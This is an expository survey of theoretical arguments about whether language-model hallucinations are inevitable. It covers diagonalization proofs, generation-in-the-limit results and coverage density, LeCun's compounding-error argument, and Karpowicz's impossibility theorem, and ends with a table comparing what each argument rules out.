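Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns one answer to every question, and the truth as a function that gives each question its only correct answer. They define a model as hallucinating if, however many examples it trains on, it still gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof uses diagonalization, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Suppose a program can list all the models in some set, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Number the questions as well, and write down every model's answer to every question:

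| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **4** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 7 | 3 | **9** |
| Truth | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The true answer to each question is the answer on the diagonal plus 1, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. If the true answer to question n instead differs from the answers of all the first n models, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 50 is wrong on every question from the 50th onwards.

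All current language models fit on one such list, because their running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. There is therefore a single truth that each of them gets wrong on at least one question. But no program can list every computable model. If one could, the truth built from the list would also be computable and would appear somewhere on the list, say in row 80, where it would have to differ from itself on question 80. Xu and colleagues therefore prove only that for each computable model there is some truth it gets wrong, and this truth may differ from model to model. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gets a single truth for all computable models by allowing truths that no program can compute.

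The argument's weakness is that it defines the truth using the models' answers, whereas the year a bridge opened doesn't depend on what any model outputs. The theorem shows that every model fails on some possible truth, but not that every model fails on the actual one. For example, the theorem also applies to a program that answers multiplication questions with a calculator, but that program fails only if the truth is defined so that a product such as 17 × 23 is not 391.

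Some limits of this kind do apply to ordinary truths. Xu and colleagues point out that no program can decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic (a standard formal language for mathematics), whether one follows from the other. Other tasks are possible in principle but take too long, such as listing every string of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or more than 10³⁰. A model that must answer every such question will get some wrong, but a model can be allowed to decline.

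Xu and colleagues accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers a question outside its training data, but add that a model that answers even one such question hallucinates in some possible world. The second claim is correct, and it is close to Bouyamourn's argument about two worlds that agree on all the training text. It rules out a guarantee for every possible world, but users need correct answers only in the actual one.

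They also exempt models that use outside knowledge. The proof first fixes the model's answers and then chooses a truth that contradicts them. This doesn't work if the model looks up its answers in a database of true facts, because changing the truth would also change the database and therefore the answers.

### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

Suzuki and colleagues argue that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters less than the probability that a user asks one of them. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onwards makes infinitely many errors, but a user encounters one only about once in a million questions.

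Some training method can provably make the probability of an error as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is, given enough training examples with correct answers. The method used in the proof memorizes its training examples. Long questions are rare, and a large enough training set contains nearly all the short ones, so the model can look up the answer to almost every question it receives. This result is compatible with the statistical lower bound on base models' error rates, because that bound falls as fewer facts appear only once in the training data.

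The amount of data required is impractically large. Suppose people write questions with 26 letters and a space, and 99% of the questions have at most 20 characters. According to the formula in the proof, getting the error rate below 3% with 97% confidence would take about 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method could succeed with much less data without assumptions about the structure of language or truth.

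They use memorization to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors of actual models, but they don't present it as a practical method. If a chatbot invents a reference, the cause lies in its data, training or limited computing time, all of which developers can improve. The theorem does not show that any feasible improvement would be enough.

### Learning to say only valid things

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a more encouraging result about a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know an infinite list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every string. After each example, the learner must produce a string that belongs to the secret language and has not appeared yet, and it gets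 no feedback on whether it was right. The game can be applied to truth by treating each candidate language as the set of statements that would be true in one possible world.

The learner wins if it makes no more errors after some finite time. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown earlier that, for many lists, no learner can work out which language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can still win for every list.

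Suppose that numbers stand in for strings and that the candidates are, in this order, all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The adversary has picked the even numbers. A learner that keeps the first candidate consistent with the examples would stay with the whole numbers forever, because every even number is also a whole number, and it would go on naming odd numbers.

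Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by looking for *critical* candidates. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. The learner always names a new number from the last critical candidate on the list:

- After the example 12, this is the multiples of 3. The even numbers don't lie inside the multiples of 3, so they are not critical. The learner names 3, which is wrong.
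- The example 8 rules out the multiples of 3. The last critical candidate is now the multiples of 4, so the learner names only even numbers.
- The example 6 rules out the multiples of 4, and the learner moves to the even numbers.

With an infinite list, the learner considers one more candidate at each step. Any earlier candidate that does not contain the whole secret language is missing at least one of that language's strings, which eventually appears as an example. Once this has happened for every such candidate, the secret language is always critical. Every critical candidate further down the list is contained in it, so the learner's output is valid.

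The learner can know in advance how many examples it needs if the list of possible sets is finite, but with an infinite list it may never know that its errors have stopped. Suppose the secret set contains 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus the stray numbers 3, 8 and 27. Suppose also that the list includes every set made of a regular sequence plus finitely many strays. However many examples the learner has seen, all of them might be strays, so no other number is certain to belong. It can still guess the next number by adding the gap between the two largest examples to the largest. From 8 and 27 it gets 46, which is wrong, but from 30 and 50 it gets 70, which is right. Once two multiples of 10 above 27 have appeared, its guesses are always right, though it has no way to prove it.

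This guarantee is too weak for most users, since a learner that states a million falsehoods before it stops making errors would still satisfy it. It also relies on strong assumptions. Every example must be valid, whereas real training text contains falsehoods, and the secret language must be on the list. The learner can also choose what to talk about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a version in which the learner has to complete a given prompt, but a valid completion need not be informative. For example, the learner could complete "The bridge opened in" with "the rain" instead of a year.

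### How much of the language the learner covers

A learner can also win while producing only a tiny share of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner that names only powers of 10 when the secret language contains all positive whole numbers. To measure coverage, researchers put the strings of the language in order, for instance by importance, and ask what share of the first n strings the learner produces before the adversary reveals them. The lower density is the worst-case share that the learner sustains as n grows.

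The original algorithm's output can have zero density. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, found an algorithm that always achieves a density of at least 1/2. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more, because even if the learner knows the secret language, the adversary can keep revealing the first string that neither side has named, and so take about half of the language's strings.

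Cai and colleagues reach a guaranteed density of 1/2 with a simpler algorithm. It considers further candidates only after no example has overturned its current guess for a long waiting time, which grows exponentially. Examples that overturn a guess then become so rare that they reduce the coverage only negligibly. If the adversary must fix the order of its examples in advance, a learner that makes random choices can raise the guaranteed density to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the best possible.

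The limit of 1/2 comes from the rule that only new strings count, but a chatbot can repeat true things it has read. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that a learner can cover the whole language if it may repeat known strings in any fixed share of its outputs, however small.

Missing examples are a more serious problem. Kleinberg and Wei prove that if the adversary reveals only part of the language, with density α, the best guarantee is α/2. A learner that sees only 10% of the language can be guaranteed to cover only 5% of it.

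High average coverage can also hide large gaps. Suppose a learner names every whole number except those from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k. The skipped stretches grow without limit, but the learner's density is still 1 because they make up a vanishing share of all numbers. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage in every large region separately. They prove that, for some lists, any learner that eventually makes no errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the secret language almost empty. If nearby strings have similar meanings, such a learner would end up saying only true things but hardly anything about some subjects.

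*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) calculates the best possible local coverage for each language on the list when the strings lie along a line. Depending on the list, this value can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and a single learner can achieve it for every language on the list. When the strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, a single learner can't always do this. Better coverage of one possible secret language can mean worse coverage of another, so a designer has to decide which matters more.

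### What a few errors buy

A learner could also keep making errors forever, but more and more rarely. For example, one that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 10 errors in its first 1,000 steps and 20 in its first million.

Strauss and colleagues show that allowing such errors can greatly improve coverage when the adversary withholds most of the language. If the examples have a density of 10%, the guaranteed coverage rises from 5% to 90%. Coverage counts every valid string the learner produces, however late, so the learner can scatter doubtful strings thinly among safe ones. The valid ones add to its coverage, and the invalid ones make up a vanishing share of its output.

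*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies collections of languages that are too large to list. In some of them, a learner must make infinitely many errors but can keep its long-run error rate at zero. For every error rate above zero, there is also a collection in which that is the lowest rate a learner can achieve. In the worst collections, the adversary can prevent a learner from producing even one valid string. Collections this large are mostly of theoretical interest, because all languages with finite descriptions, such as grammars or programs, can be listed.

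The trade-off resembles the one between answering and abstaining. A learner that must eventually stop making errors has to give up many true statements that it cannot distinguish from false ones. Tolerating a few errors lets it keep more of them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. An error rate that vanishes only in the long run is little guide to whether the next answer is correct.

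### Do errors multiply with length?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that models which write one token after another "cannot be made factual". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, independently of the other tokens, and that the answer can never return. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000. The bound for guaranteed safe AI has the same form but describes the worst case. LeCun uses it to estimate what actually happens, so his assumptions have to be roughly true.

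The formula does not show that e has a lower limit. If training reduced e to 0.00001, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 99% of the time. Many tokens also have almost no chance of being wrong, and a model can abstain when it has low confidence in a riskier one, such as a year.

Errors are not independent either. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens on average, but its errors come in groups of ten because it repeats the same mistake. A group then occurs once per 10,000 tokens on average, so about 90% of 1,000-token answers contain no error, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

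The most doubtful assumption is that a model cannot recover. Suppose a model that is off track returns to a correct line of reasoning with probability r at each token. In the long run, it must leave the track as often as it returns. If p is the share of time it spends on track, then p · e = (1 − p) · r, which gives

p = r / (e + r)

For e = 0.001 and r = 0.05, the model is on track 98% of the time, however long the text is.

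The 98% is the chance that the model is on track at a given moment, such as when it states its final result. The chance that it has never gone off track is still 37% after 1,000 tokens. The 98% is more relevant for a mathematical problem where only the final result counts. In a biography, a false date remains false even if the next sentence is correct, so recovery helps only if the model goes back and corrects the date.

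Evidence from actual models is mixed. Some of the wrong references in *HalluHard* reappeared later in the same conversation, so errors can persist. But Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check that removed many wrong answers, so a fresh attempt can expose errors, except those a model makes consistently.

Formal proofs are the clearest counterexample to the formula. With e = 0.001 and no recovery from errors, even a text of 20,000 tokens would be correct only about twice in a billion attempts, yet the Lean proof that Alpöge found with Claude has about 17 million lines. Lean can reject a faulty step so that the system can try again. Long outputs can therefore be correct when an exact checker is available, but this approach doesn't help with claims that no program can check.

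LeCun's alternative is a system that plans its output before producing it. A learned world model would predict the consequences of each possible output in an abstract form, without generating every word or pixel. The system would then search for the output that best meets its objective, which includes penalties for breaking rules.

Such a system would not have to fix its output one token at a time, but guaranteeing truth would also require proving that the world model is accurate, that the cost function is lowest for true statements, and that the search finds the minimum. The last two can sometimes be proved for physical constraints, but nobody knows how to write such a cost function for truth in general. The diagonal argument also applies to any computable system, including both LeCun's design and the models he criticizes.

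### Four properties that conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle inside the model. He describes a language model as an auction in which its components, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

1. The components report their knowledge truthfully.
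2. The combined answer is no more confident than the components' knowledge justifies.
3. Every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
4. The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

According to the theorem, no way of combining the components can secure all four when the components compete over a fact they all hold. Karpowicz proves versions of it for an idealized auction, for components that report probabilities, and for the transformer. Each version has its own assumptions, and he does not claim they are the same theorem.

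The version with probabilities relies on Jensen's inequality, a basic fact about curved functions. Suppose two components give the token that actually comes next probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses (−log of the probability) are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gives the token 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. This is lower than the components' average loss, and Karpowicz treats such a gap as confidence that the components did not supply. If both components had given the token 0.6, there would be no gap.

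A gap of this kind does not make an answer false. In the example, the model gives the right token a higher probability than the components do on average, which is a reason to combine the components. In the transformer version, the gap is positive for every way of dividing the network's scores into finitely many contributions, and its size depends on the division. The gap appears for both true and false answers, so it cannot by itself distinguish them. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that outputs must be incorrect, and that an answer with excess confidence may be right.

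Karpowicz's own example shows that the conflict can be mild. A user asks about the outcome of trade negotiations, and the model knows that they took place but not how they ended. It could invent an agreement, or it could say that the two countries were negotiating and that it doesn't know the result. The second answer is truthful and uses everything the model knows. Its only fault, according to Karpowicz, is that users may find it less satisfying than a decisive invention, which a developer who wants truth can accept.

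Karpowicz also argues that no signal inside a model can certify truth in the worst case, because the facts lie outside the model. He proves that, under certain conditions, a program can instead check whether an answer follows from a chosen body of evidence. As with Bouyamourn's evidential closure, an answer that passes can still be false if the evidence is wrong, and a true answer can fail because the evidence doesn't imply it.

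### What the arguments rule out

The table compares the four arguments, taking their assumptions as given.

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | A model that answers every question correctly whatever the truth is | Correct answers about the actual world; abstention; an error rate as low as one likes |
| Generation in the limit | For some infinite lists, knowing when the errors have stopped, or covering every region well | Producing only valid statements from some point on |
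| Compounding errors | Long texts without errors, if the error rate per token is fixed and the model can't correct itself | Lower error rates, correction and abstention |
| Karpowicz's theorem | All four ideal properties at once, when components compete over a shared fact | True answers that are incomplete or less satisfying |

None of the arguments shows that a model must answer any particular factual question wrongly. A system can therefore guarantee truth in a limited domain if it has a correct source or an exact checker and abstains on everything else. But the diagonal argument does rule out a model that learns only from examples, answers every question and is right in every possible world. Training alone is also a weak basis for a guarantee for all inputs, because hostile prompts can undo the tendencies it instils.
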